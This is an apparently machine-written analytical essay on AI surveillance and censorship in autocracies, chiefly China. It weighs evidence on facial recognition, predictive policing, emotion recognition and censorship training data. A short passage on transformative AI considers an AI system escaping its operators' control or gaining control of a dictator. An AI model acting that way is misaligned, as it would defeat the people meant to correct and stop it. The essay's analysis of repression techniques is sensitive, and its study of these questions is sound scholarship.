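# Whether lessons from present-day AI surveillance carry over to transformative AI in autocracies

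## When does a finding about today's AI surveillance hold for more powerful AI?

AI surveillance means watching a population, sorting it and predicting what its members will do, using software that learns patterns from data. Police forces in democracies use it too, but the best-known examples come from autocracies, states whose rulers voters cannot remove, and especially from China. Since about 2018 scholars have argued over whether it makes autocrats more secure. Nearly all their evidence concerns systems far weaker than the AI that companies are now building. How much of what they learned from face-matching cameras and censorship filters would hold for software that could do the work of a trained intelligence officer, or run the security ministry?

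### What the systems do, and what a ruler wants from them

Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers and reports a match if that list is close enough to one made from an identity photograph. With street cameras, police can use it to follow one person across a city or identify people in a crowd. Predictive policing software uses records such as past arrests, travel and phone use to estimate where trouble is likely, or who is likely to cause it. It usually produces a risk score, and somebody has to decide how high a score justifies a police visit. Sentiment analysis software, trained on labelled examples, sorts posts into categories such as approving, angry and indifferent, and officials read the totals. Closely related programs pick out posts for censors to delete.

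AI surveillance depends on other technology and on people. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) describe AI as one layer in a stack that also includes biometric databases, device tracking and payment systems, many of them older than recent machine learning. AI adds speed, scale and adaptability. In Xinjiang, the western Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, the authorities have combined biometric data, phone tracking and automated risk scores on an unprecedented scale. But neighbourhood committees and local police stations still do much of China's surveillance in person.

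A ruler wants an AI surveillance system to find opponents before they organise. He also wants to learn from it what everyone else thinks, so that he knows a policy is hated before people protest. Finally, he wants it to deter opposition, which it can do even when it works badly, because a person who believes the camera will recognise her may stay at home even if it wouldn't. Finding opponents and deterring them are compatible, but both make it harder to learn what people think, because people who expect to be punished for frankness stop being frank.

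### The dictator's dilemma

Political scientists call this conflict the dictator's dilemma. The more a ruler represses, the less the ruler can learn about what people think. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, the economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998) illustrated this with the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for the instrument, and Nero concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen. Because he could command applause, he could not use it to judge whether he played well.

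Timur Kuran, also an economist, analyzed the subjects' side of the problem. He uses the term preference falsification for publicly stating a political opinion that differs from one's private opinion, because of fear or social pressure. Self-censorship is keeping silent on a subject. The difference matters for anyone who feeds public speech to a machine, because self-censorship leaves gaps in the data, while preference falsification adds false entries. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) models each person as weighing the rewards and punishments for a public stand against the discomfort of betraying a private one. The rewards of siding with the opposition grow with its apparent size, so each person has a tipping point, a level of visible opposition at which changing sides becomes worthwhile. When a few people with low tipping points change sides, the opposition looks larger, which leads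 the next few to join, and a government that seemed unshakeable can fall after a minor event.

This surprises rulers' opponents and outside observers too. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found that his position was very secure. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the movement against him, told close associates that the Shah would stay in power.

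East Germany in 1989 is the standard case of a state taken by surprise despite heavy surveillance. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, who was in East Berlin that autumn, wrote in a 2014 piece on the fall of the Berlin Wall that he had seen no hint of a regime in trouble. He cites an estimate by the Stasi, the East German security ministry, that Leipzig, where the mass protests began, had only a few hundred activists. Kuran's explanation, in *Now out of Never* (1991), is that East Europeans had hidden their dislike of their governments so well that they misled one another about the chances of a successful uprising.

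Fear was only part of the problem, though. According to Popplewell (1992), in *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989*, the ministry gave the ruling party a distorted picture of society because its officers shared the party's ideological blind spots. One former officer claimed that the Stasi had reported shortages among the population for years. The same officer recalled that local offices compiled reports from the grass roots, which provincial offices condensed further, until the original information no longer reached headquarters.

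How much danger the dilemma poses is a separate matter, and Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, built a small mathematical game to find out. A ruler is popular with probability *p*, but neither he nor the opposition can observe this directly. Both see the same public signal, such as a cheering crowd. A popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular one gets them anyway with probability *q*, and *q* rises with repression, because frightened people cheer. After a show of support, the chance that the ruler really is popular is

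*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

Suppose *p* is 30 per cent. In a mild regime where *q* is 20 per cent, cheering raises the estimate to 68 per cent, and the opposition may well decide that a challenge is not worthwhile. In a harsh regime where *q* is 90 per cent, cheering raises the estimate only to 32 per cent, so the ruler learns almost nothing from it.

Repression has a second effect in the game: it makes calling out the security forces cheaper, since they are already on the payroll. The harshest rulers therefore call them out routinely and survive, though many of the deployments are needless. The mildest rulers can trust that their public support is real. A ruler in between is in more trouble. With *q* at 50 per cent the estimate is 46 per cent, and if calling out the troops would lose him 60 per cent of what holding power is worth, he does better to gamble that the support is real, but he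 falls if it is not. Gehlbach and his co-authors have in mind Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania, who stepped onto a balcony in late 1989 expecting support, was jeered, and was dead within four days.

So more repression does not always make a ruler less safe, and rulers have ways to ease the dilemma. The journal version of the same work, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), finds that partly competitive elections can allow a ruler to repress more, because they release some discontent in a controlled way. Martin Dimitrov's *Dictatorship and Information*, a study of communist Bulgaria and China based on documents written for regime insiders, goes further. It argues that the dilemma can be solved and that plentiful information lengthens the life of a dictatorship, though it cannot guarantee survival for ever.

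The formula also implies that using AI to better analyze the same cheering crowd would not change *q*. To do that, the ruler needs a source of information that fear has not already shaped. If he had one and the opposition did not, the game's basic assumption that both sides are equally uninformed would no longer hold.

### Harari and his critics

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) argued that AI might supply this kind of advantage. He treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships centralise them. Centralisation worked less well in the twentieth century because nobody at the centre could process all the information fast enough to decide well, and Harari gives this as one reason why the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American.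 Machine learning removes that bottleneck. It also improves with more data, so a state that ignores privacy and pools everything about a billion people should have better algorithms than one with partial records on a million. Harari concluded that centralisation, once a handicap for authoritarian regimes, "may become their decisive advantage".

Harari's second argument concerns new kinds of data. He imagines North Koreans wearing bracelets that track their blood pressure and brain activity, so that the state could detect anger when they look at a picture of Kim Jong Un. If such a device worked, people could no longer protect themselves by keeping a straight face.

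Four years later, the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) replied in *Spirals of Delusion*. They start from the need of every government to find out whether its policies worked. Democracies have elections, a free press and an opposition that gains by pointing out failures. Autocracies suppress most of these and rely on statistics, which officials then have reason to falsify. For decades, Chinese local officials won promotion through economic growth, and they often manipulated the growth figures. During the national campaign against rural poverty, some moved villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics. Software trained on such figures also learns their distortions.

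AI surveillance may also make an autocracy's mistakes worse. If police train a model on arrest records, it will send them towards the groups they already suspect, and the new arrests will seem to prove it right. This happens in democracies too, but there the people targeted can protest with some hope of success. In an autocracy, officials share the model's biases and nobody can correct either. Automatically deleting complaints does similar damage, because complaints were one way leaders learned of their mistakes.

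Farrell (2023) put the point more bluntly in a later account of the quarrel, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, writing that "garbage in most definitely leads to garbage out". He called the 2022 essay's bold statements plausibility claims and pointed to Eddie Yang's experiment on Chinese censorship as firmer support.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Harari's main claim is about what happens to information once it reaches the centre, while his critics' is about how good that information is. Both could be right, since an autocracy might process its data superbly even if the data is bad.

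The 2022 essay also makes some arguments that have held up much better than others. It argued that skill in a single task, such as recommending short videos, does not transfer easily to another, so success depends on human engineers who apply what they learned from one task to the next. That was a fair description of machine learning at the time, but general-purpose models have since made it outdated. The essay also argued that officials falsify figures when their careers depend on those figures, and advances in software have not changed that.

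By 2026 few specialists hold either position in its pure form. Carrozza and colleagues report that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising as digital control has deepened, and they cite the 2022 "white paper" protests against Covid lockdowns, which spread despite heavy censorship. They acknowledge that surveillance may be suppressing other dissent that nobody sees. Speaking with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, the political scientist Molly Roberts expects people to use AI both to organise and to repress, as they did social media. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) is more sceptical, on the grounds that any system strict enough to catch real threats will also flag many innocent people.

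### Three ways in which AI could become more powerful

Transformative AI is AI that can do most of the work of skilled people, including intelligence analysts, censors and police planners. The term covers at least three changes, which could happen at different times.

In one scenario, AI becomes as good as human analysts. It reads the same files, catches irony and code words, and connects a remark in one report with a payment in another, but does this for everybody instead of a few hundred suspects. The rest of the agency stays the same. People still decide what to collect, officials still write the reports, and police still make the arrests.

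In another scenario, AI runs the agency. It chooses whom to watch, gives the orders and reports to the ruler, with few people in between. This would affect problems that better analysis does not. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that surveillance alone does not enforce an autocrat's orders, because he still depends on henchmen who can shirk, defect or disobey. An agency with fewer people has fewer who can do so, although people or machines must still make the arrests.

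The last change is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of those in charge and they cannot correct or stop it. In 2018 Harari set this possibility aside. He thought AI was frightening because it would probably always obey its masters. That view is hard to reconcile with his later warning that an AI could gain control of a dictator.

As of December 2026, the strongest models can carry out long, multi-step jobs on their own and complete programming work that would take a professional a day or more. AI that matches a human analyst at text-based desk work is therefore no longer a remote prospect.

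### Sorting findings by their causes

A finding about present systems holds for more powerful AI when what caused it does not depend on the limits of the AI that researchers studied. Applying this test means asking why a system failed or succeeded, and whether that cause would remain if the AI were more powerful. Failures have three kinds of causes.

A **capability limit** is a weakness that goes away when the AI improves, even if its data stays the same. Harari recounts that in October 2017 Israeli security forces arrested a Palestinian labourer who had posted "good morning" beside a photograph of himself with a bulldozer, because Facebook's software had translated the words as "hurt them". A better translator would have translated the same words correctly.

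Better AI cannot overcome an **information limit**, because the data do not contain the answer. If an East German was ready to march but had told nobody, and perhaps did not yet know it himself, the Stasi's files held nothing that could reveal this to any analyst.

An **incentive limit** remains because the people who supply, enter or report data gain by distorting it. China had an online system for reporting disease outbreaks when Covid appeared in Wuhan, but city officials kept declaring "no new cases" until important local political meetings were over.

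Better software would often solve only some of a surveillance system's problems. In the East German city of Erfurt, the Stasi opened about 3,000 of the 90,000 letters that people posted each day. Software could have read all 90,000 and sent Berlin the originals instead of summaries of summaries. It would not have stopped letter writers who suspected that the post was unsafe from choosing their words carefully.

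Capability limits and information limits are also easy to confuse, since both cause errors. The obvious check is to run a stronger model on the same data. If it makes fewer errors, capability was at least part of the problem. If errors stop falling as models improve, the data may lack the answer, or may contain it in a form no model can yet use. A poor score is therefore weak evidence of an information limit. To show that one exists, researchers have to examine how the data were produced and what people left out.

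Which findings may fail depends on how AI changes. Analyst-level AI removes capability limits but little else if the data stay the same. An AI that runs the agency could order new kinds of data and do without some of the officials who falsify existing data, so information and incentive limits may not hold either. If the ruler loses control of the AI, even a well-supported finding may no longer apply to his power, because the system no longer serves his aims.

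Findings that surveillance works need the same scrutiny as findings that it fails. Carrozza and colleagues find that cameras and movement tracking have made it much harder for Chinese dissidents to organise anonymously, because the state can match names to faces and phones. Better AI would strengthen that ability, so the finding should carry over as long as the ruler controls the system. Their explanation of why protest continues anyway may only partly carry over. Unpaid wages and seized land anger people however good the software is, so that part should hold. But the protesters also relied on word of mouth, groups that met in person and ways of evading digital controls, and some of these methods may work only because today's systems are not yet good enough to stop them.

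## How well do today's systems work, compared with what officials and vendors claim?

Most of what outsiders know about police AI in autocracies comes from the companies that sell it and the officials who buy it. Better evidence exists, but it measures different things in different places. Economists have measured how facial recognition affected protest in China, but couldn't see how often the software was wrong. London's police publish their system's error rates, but they use it to look for people wanted for ordinary crimes.

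### The claims, and why they run high

In November 2017, a magazine of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, told its readers that "20 million cameras are protecting you, leaving criminals with nowhere to hide". The article was about Skynet, a national project that began in 2011 to put video cameras in major public gathering places. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) quote it in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, and note that China publishes no comprehensive count of its cameras. Outside estimates are generally in the hundreds of millions, and one report puts Skynet alone at 600 million. Even an exact count would not show how many of the cameras work, how many feed face-matching software, or whether anybody acts on a match.

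*AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8 per cent in 2025 and calls AI a main driver of China's growing safety. It describes traffic robots, robotic dogs, fraud warnings and earthquake alerts, but none of these examples shows that AI caused the fall. Recorded crime can drop because people commit fewer crimes, victims report fewer or police record fewer. To credit AI with the fall, researchers would have to compare crime in cities that adopted it with crime in similar cities that did not.

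Vendors make the boldest claims. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes a police equipment exhibition in Beijing in June 2026, where firms showed devices that they said could assess a suspect's health, mental state, risk level and core motivation. The surveillance company Tiandy demonstrated a camera for rooms where suspects await interrogation. The company says the camera measures the heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and blood flow of up to six people in about ten seconds, with more than 90 per cent accuracy. That figure means little without a definition of accuracy, because a heart-rate reading could count as accurate if it is within two beats per minute of the true rate, or within twenty.

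Buyers have reasons to exaggerate too. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court ordered every Chinese court to "develop a competent artificial intelligence system by 2025". A court president facing that deadline has good reason to announce a system and little reason to admit that it doesn't work. The vendor wants the next contract, and a failed test would embarrass them both, so neither has much interest in rigorous testing. This is an incentive limit, and it would affect reports about far more capable AI in the same way.

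Ryan and colleagues warn that their own sources may be unreliable, because state adopters and vendors both have a motive to exaggerate what their systems can do. Some of the capabilities, they write, may be marketing and propaganda. They did not check the claims in detail because, they argue, even gross exaggeration shows what the government would like to have. That is reasonable for a report on human rights, but it makes their chapter on police, courts and prisons better evidence of what the government intends than of how well the systems work. The chapter therefore does not support their executive summary's description of AI turning China's system of control into "a precision instrument".

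The "City Brain" in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, is an operations centre that opened in 2018. It tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to rubbish violations, and by 2021 Western media reported that it was connected to at least 290,000 cameras. In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in Pudong, put out a tender for software to watch crowds in real time and set off alarms. The town predicted in the tender that the software would "completely overturn" the old way of patrolling the streets. But it wrote this before the software existed, and the Chinese sources don't make clear how the system works in practice.

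### What facial recognition did to protest in China

The best evidence that police AI works comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which does not rely on anyone's description of the technology. From almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019, the paper identifies 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. It also takes 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. It uses both datasets to track each prefecture, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter.

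Police buy more AI software where there is unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a quantity varies), its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter. A simple comparison of prefectures would therefore mislead, because those with the most AI might have the most unrest even if the AI was working well.

The economists needed something that stirs up protest but has nothing to do with police purchases, and they used the weather. On a day when people are protesting somewhere in China, local conditions affect whether people elsewhere come out too. A statistical procedure searched 18 weather variables and their combinations for the best predictors of unrest, and the result was a score for how favourable each prefecture's weather was to protest. They then estimated an equation that, leaving out the controls, is

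unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (weather × AI).

Here AI is the total amount the local police had bought up to the previous quarter. The controls remove lasting differences between prefectures and anything that affected the whole country at once. The coefficient *b* is the effect of protest-friendly weather where police have an average amount of AI, and *c* is how much that effect changes when they have one standard deviation more. In the baseline estimate *b* is 0.92 and *c* is −0.23, so the additional AI cuts the effect of the weather by a quarter. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, a similar increase in both AI and cameras cut it by about half.

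The economists tested whether better-run prefectures could explain the result by repeating the analysis with AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals, schools and banks. They found no similar effect. Past unrest by itself did not make a prefecture less sensitive to the weather either, and allowing for police hiring barely changed the estimate. The police also seem to have used the AI they bought, since a year after a purchase they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks.

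The study still has weak points. Only the weather varies randomly, so a police force that bought more AI may also have recruited more informers or settled more grievances, and the controls could miss that. The baseline estimate is imprecise, with a standard error half the size of the effect. The data on unrest come from news reports, so if police who buy AI also become better at keeping protests out of the news, recorded unrest will fall even if actual unrest does not. Beraja and colleagues reply that the authorities have generally not censored news of local unrest, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. This makes the censorship explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

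Even taken at face value, the result is narrower than the word "AI-tocracy" suggests. AI reduced the surges in protest that came with favourable weather, but made little difference at other times. The economists write that they do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI. They also measured contracts and protests, but not what police did with the technology. Officers may have identified the right organisers and stopped them. They may equally have visited large numbers of harmless people, or done very little while people stayed home for fear of being watched. All three would produce the same coefficient, but they would not all respond to better software. Better software would make identification more precise, but fear of the cameras might already deter as much protest as it can.

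Purchases by foreign governments are further evidence, though mostly of what rulers expect from these systems. Beraja, Kao and colleagues, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China made the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. China's exports leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies, which were more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, but not in the two years before. Mature democracies showed no such pattern. Imports of Chinese weapons rose at similar times, so the AI purchases seem to be part of a wider effort to tighten control.

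Among the autocracies and weak democracies that imported the most Chinese AI in times of high unrest, one of 21 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 among those that imported less. Only six countries made the transition, so the difference is weak evidence that AI entrenches regimes. If imports made no difference, chance alone would still put one or none of the six in the heavy-importing group about one time in nine. Beraja and colleagues warn that the sample is small. They also suggest that buying AI and weakening elections may both follow from a government's decision to tighten control, in which case the AI need not have caused the decline.

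### Finding people the police already know

Journalists with years of experience in China describe a system that can be very good at following a particular person. Their newsletter piece, *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025), recounts trips to Xinjiang and other sensitive areas. Police located them surprisingly quickly and traced people they had spoken to. Sometimes plain-clothes officers were waiting when they arrived at a railway station or airport.

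Facial recognition may have had little to do with it. The journalists explain the system with a police handbook that Tsinghua University published in 2018, which includes screenshots of software used in Hunan province. Without a court order, an officer with a login could see a person's hotel check-ins as they happened, along with their train and plane journeys, call records and bank records, and could get a warning when someone labelled high-risk entered the area. If a reporter with that label buys a train ticket, the police know where to wait. The journalists also found the system patchy. Many local officers had not learned to enter data properly, records arrived late and cameras failed. The journalists think the system has improved as more of daily life has moved onto phones, because a gap in one source of data matters less when there are many others.

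The official success stories are of the same kind. In 2020 the newspaper of China's police ministry described how Hangzhou's system matched a man in the street to a known fugitive, and how officers arrested him within 17 minutes. After the 2022 "white paper" protests, according to Ryan and colleagues, police turned up at the homes of people who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer. Something other than their faces probably identified them, and the phone trackers that Chinese police had been acquiring since the 2010s are an obvious candidate. Neither case required software to predict who might cause trouble, because police were locating a known fugitive in the first and identifying people who had already protested in the second.

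The most useful figures on error rates in the street come from London, where the Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition to find people on a watchlist (*Live Facial Recognition*). The force's own *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the cameras led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. Over the same year, the system wrongly flagged ten people, eight of them black, and police arrested none of them, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The cameras scanned more than three million faces, so there was about one false alert for every 300,000. A later Metropolitan Police release, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, reports a similar rate, with 12 false alerts in a year among more than three million faces, and more than 2,100 arrests in all.

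Neither side of the argument over the cameras is satisfied with these figures. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, pointed out that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest, so a correct match often does not lead to one. The figures also leave out false negatives, the wanted people who walked past undetected. Laboratory testers can count both kinds of mistake because they know who is in every photograph. On the street, police discover a false alert when an officer stops the wrong person, but they have no record of misses. To count those, they would have to put volunteers on the watchlist and send them past the cameras.

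A low rate of false matches doesn't guarantee that the cameras find wanted people, either. London's railway police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces. It produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. In Croydon, in south London, about 470,000 people passed fixed cameras in six months, which led to 173 arrests (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026). The rail trial's single false match can hardly explain the difference. Perhaps few wanted people went through the stations, or perhaps the software failed to recognise those who did. In the first case, better software would have helped little.

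How accurate London's system would be in an autocracy depends a lot on the size of the watchlist. Beraja and colleagues report that in 2018 a police department in Heilongjiang, a province in north-east China, signed a contract for a facial-recognition system covering at least 30 million people. Each extra entry is another chance for a stranger to resemble somebody on the list. If the chance of a false match with any single entry is *f*, and *f* is very small, the chance of a false match somewhere on a list of *N* people is roughly *N* × *f*. Suppose a London watchlist held 15,000 names. A list of 30 million is 2,000 times as long, so with the same software and settings, one false alert per 300,000 faces would become one per 150.

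The real figure could be better, since most passers-by would be on a list that long, and their own photograph would usually be the closest match. Police can also require a closer match before the system raises an alert, but the system will then miss more of the people they want. Better face-matching reduces this trade-off. Improvements in AI help a ruler more directly with identification than with any other task in this section, because the picture contains the information needed to identify the person.

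### Predicting who or where

Predictive policing has a much weaker record, though nearly all the independent evidence comes from democracies. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 predictions made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018 by software from Geolitica, an American company formerly called PredPol. The software used crime reports to predict each day where and when particular kinds of crime were most likely. Fewer than 100 of the predictions matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported, a success rate below half a per cent.

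How the reporters reached that number matters more for autocracies than the number itself. If an officer goes to the predicted place and no crime occurs, either the prediction was wrong or the officer's presence prevented the crime. The reporters therefore counted only predictions for places that police had not visited, which required patrol records. Most of the police forces they asked said they had no such records or that the records were not public, and one supplied only two days' worth. *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that only Plainfield provided enough records.

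A method that is right half a per cent of the time would be of very little use to a police chief deciding where to send a patrol car, because more than 99 in 100 of its predictions match no reported crime. It could still be better than guessing, since any particular crime is rare in a given place on a given day. Some of the apparent failures may also be crimes that nobody reported.

Plainfield's results don't show that Chinese predictions are equally poor. Plainfield's software had crime reports to learn from, while Chinese police can draw on travel, phone and payment records for named people, which should help them predict the movements of someone already under suspicion. But political trouble is harder to learn from than burglary, because people planning a protest have every reason to hide it from the police, whereas burglary victims usually have a reason to report the crime. Predictions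 are also harder to check in an autocracy. If officers visit everyone on a list of likely protesters and no protest follows, they can call the list a success, and nobody outside the police can tell who stayed at home because of the visit and who had never meant to go.

Chinese institutions are nevertheless designing systems that go well beyond Plainfield's. In February 2026, the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, described a series of patents. One, from the Fujian Police Academy, covers a system that combines microphones, cameras and official reports to detect an unusual build-up of people before it becomes a "mass incident", the official term for protests, strikes and riots. When the system misses an incident, it reviews the recordings to improve, but it can't learn this way when police break up a crowd that would have gone home peacefully.

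Another patent, from a university in Chongqing, describes a way to identify high-risk petitioners, people who bring grievances to the government. It would rate them as high-risk if, for example, they had posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, had lacked steady work for over a year, or had not left home for a week. A patent proves only that somebody thought of a method, and it is uncertain whether police will ever use these. Many unhappy but harmless people also show these warning signs, so when real troublemakers are rare, most of the people flagged could be harmless.

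### Reading emotions and motives

The claim that a camera can measure a pulse is much easier to verify than the claim that it can detect a motive. Video can reveal a pulse because blood flow slightly changes the colour of the skin, and anyone can check the reading against a monitor on the suspect's finger. Inferring fear or anger from a fast pulse is much less reliable, since pain, illness or climbing stairs can also raise it. No instrument can check the further inference from fear to guilt or intention, and nearly everyone waiting to be interrogated is frightened, including people who have done nothing.

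Software that infers emotions from faces has a similar problem. Psychologists dispute whether facial expressions reliably reveal emotions, because people scowl when they concentrate and smile when they are nervous, and customs differ between cultures. Programmers often train such software on photographs that people have labelled "angry" or "happy", so it can learn to reproduce these labels without learning anything about what the person in the photograph felt.

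Some Chinese prisons have used emotion recognition anyway. Ryan and colleagues describe a roll-call system at Panyu Prison in Guangzhou that flags prisoners who supposedly show anger, after which a prison psychologist intervenes. Prisoners who learn this will presumably try to look calm. They may well succeed, and the system's operators could then wrongly conclude that prisoners are less angry.

Better AI should make the pulse readings more accurate, so part of the weakness is a capability limit. But if an innocent suspect and a guilty one have the same pulse and expression, more accurate readings won't tell them apart. Makers of these devices would need to show that the signals differ between innocent and guilty people before their claims to detect motives deserve much belief.

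### Why a weak system can still deter

Suppose that being caught at a protest would be 20 times as bad for someone as marching is good. She will stay home if she thinks her chance of being caught is more than one in 20. If the software catches only one marcher in 100, but she has read that criminals have nowhere to hide and thinks her chance is one in ten, it deters her as well as a far better system would.

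This might be called a panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century prison design, in which inmates could not see whether a guard was watching and had to behave as if one always was. The bluff gives a state another reason to exaggerate how well its surveillance works, in addition to sales and promotions. It also makes a few well-publicised successes very valuable. After the "white paper" protests, each visit to a protester's home warned that person and probably everyone they told.

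Some of the evidence suggests that bluff alone is not enough to deter unrest. Beraja and colleagues found that high-resolution cameras bought without facial-recognition software did not reduce later unrest. Cameras are the most visible part of the system, so they should have had some effect if appearances were enough. However, people may fear only the cameras they think can recognise them, and may learn from arrests and police visits which cities have those. NetAskari also observes that many Chinese people do not realise how much the authorities can do, and a reputation for surveillance can't deter people who are unaware of it.

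A bluff is also fragile, because each person who marches and goes unpunished gives friends reason to think that protesting is less risky. In Kuran's account of how protests grow, that could bring out the next group. The police must then either punish enough people to restore their reputation or lose it. More accurate AI would help them carry out threats that they now partly fake. But where people already believe that the cameras catch everything, it would add little deterrence until somebody tested that belief.

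### The missing error rates

No autocracy publishes the error rates of its police AI. Researchers can use contracts and news reports to measure some effects from outside, as the study of Chinese protests did, but they cannot count the innocent people the software flagged or the organisers it missed. London's ten false alerts are public because the police there report on their own cameras, and journalists and campaigners look for mistakes.

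China's courts acquit so few defendants that a verdict will rarely reveal when a system has picked out the wrong suspect. Ryan and colleagues cite official figures showing only 418 acquittals in 2024 and a conviction rate of 99.7 per cent.

They also describe Shanghai's "206 System", which iFlyTek built to combine evidence from police, prosecutors and courts. It helps officials decide whether to arrest a suspect or recommend a suspended sentence. Two academics with inside access to data from 2018 to 2021 found that decisions about arrest, detention and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the system's recommendation but did not fully disclose its data, algorithms or accuracy. By contrast, critics of COMPAS, American software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, were able to document serious racial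 disparities in its scores.

The people who run these systems may not know the error rates either. When a Shanghai prosecutor departs from a recommendation of the city's case-handling AI, for example by deciding not to prosecute, the prosecutor must explain why and send an approval form to a superior, while agreeing takes no paperwork. Over time, the files will show officials agreeing with the software more often, whether or not it is right. In Xinjiang, police had orders to follow their surveillance platform without question, even though early versions misidentified people. If a stronger AI learned from such files, the earlier software would appear to have been right in case after case, because hardly anyone had recorded a disagreement.

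## Does repression spoil the data that AI learns from?

Officials who always agree with their software spoil some of the data AI learns from. Fear also spoils the social media posts that monitoring AI learns from, because people write them with the censor in mind. Repression therefore removes the speech an AI would need to recognise dissent, which political scientists call the authoritarian data problem. If they are right, silencing people today makes future censorship software worse at detecting dissent.

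The main evidence is a study by Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, first circulated in 2023 as "The Digital Dictator's Dilemma". Yang studied software that had to learn from censored posts. Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start by learning from text from much of the world, so they may not have the same weakness.

### Two encyclopedias

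Yang's argument grew out of earlier work with Molly Roberts on two online encyclopedias. Chinese-language Wikipedia is uncensored, and China regularly blocks it. Its domestic counterpart, Baidu Baike, is censored and much larger, with over 27 million entries to Chinese-language Wikipedia's 1.3 million (Yang 2024, *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*).

Programmers use text like this to make word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words with similar neighbours get similar lists, so if writers often use "democracy" where they also use "chaotic", the two words will have similar lists. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained one set of embeddings on each encyclopedia. The two sets linked very different adjectives to democracy, freedom, equality, collective action, and people and events in Chinese history. Other software that uses the embeddings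 can inherit these links without its programmers noticing.

So censorship changes what software learns about politics, but a censor might welcome software that links democracy to chaos. To show that repression hurts the censor, Yang needed to test software on a task the censor wants done well.

### Yang's experiment

Yang chose the task of finding posts to delete. He took ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and rated their political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company, which let him approximate the methods Chinese censors use. The company's name is not public, and Farrell, who describes the study in detail, does not know how Yang obtained the model. Yang then examined how accurately AI could censor posts under different amounts of existing censorship and repression.

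Accuracy fell as repression rose, and it fell further during political crises. Adding more data from the same censored source barely improved accuracy, while adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which Chinese censors do not control, improved it significantly. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, a later version of the work, summarises the results in the same way. Neither that summary nor Farrell's account gives the size of the effects, which matters because a platform could still rely on AI if accuracy fell from 95 to 93 per cent, but a fall to 60 per cent would leave it dependent on human censors.

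Repression can leave software that detects sensitive posts with too few examples of them to learn from. Programmers train such software on posts already labelled acceptable or sensitive, and it learns a boundary between the two groups. *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) compares this to a support vector machine, an older method that places the boundary where it best separates the examples. With few examples on one side, the boundary can end up in the wrong place. For example, of 100,000 posts about a mining accident in a mild regime, 2,000 might blame the local party secretary, in a hundred different ways. In a harsh regime, only 20 might do so, in three ways, and software trained on those posts would have little chance of recognising the other 97 ways.

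How speech is suppressed also matters, because a platform can keep a copy of everything it deletes. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. The Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law recounts that a WeChat user then sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality, which never arrived (Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*). The company still had the text, and blocking it could give its software one more labelled example. But if the user decides not to send the next joke, the company has nothing to learn from. For a platform training its own software, the damage therefore comes mostly from fear rather than deletion. Developers who collect text from the public web lose the deleted posts as well.

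Crises expose the weakness because people begin to say things they had kept to themselves. In quiet times, people rarely write the kinds of posts that the software would miss. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of sensitive posts that resemble its training examples, but only 40 per cent of those that don't. If one sensitive post in 20 is unfamiliar, it catches 92 per cent overall. If a crisis makes half of them unfamiliar, it catches about 68 per cent. If the number of sensitive posts also rises from 1,000 a day to 20,000, the number it misses rises from about 80 a day to 6,500. By Kuran's reasoning, each missed post could help a protest grow.

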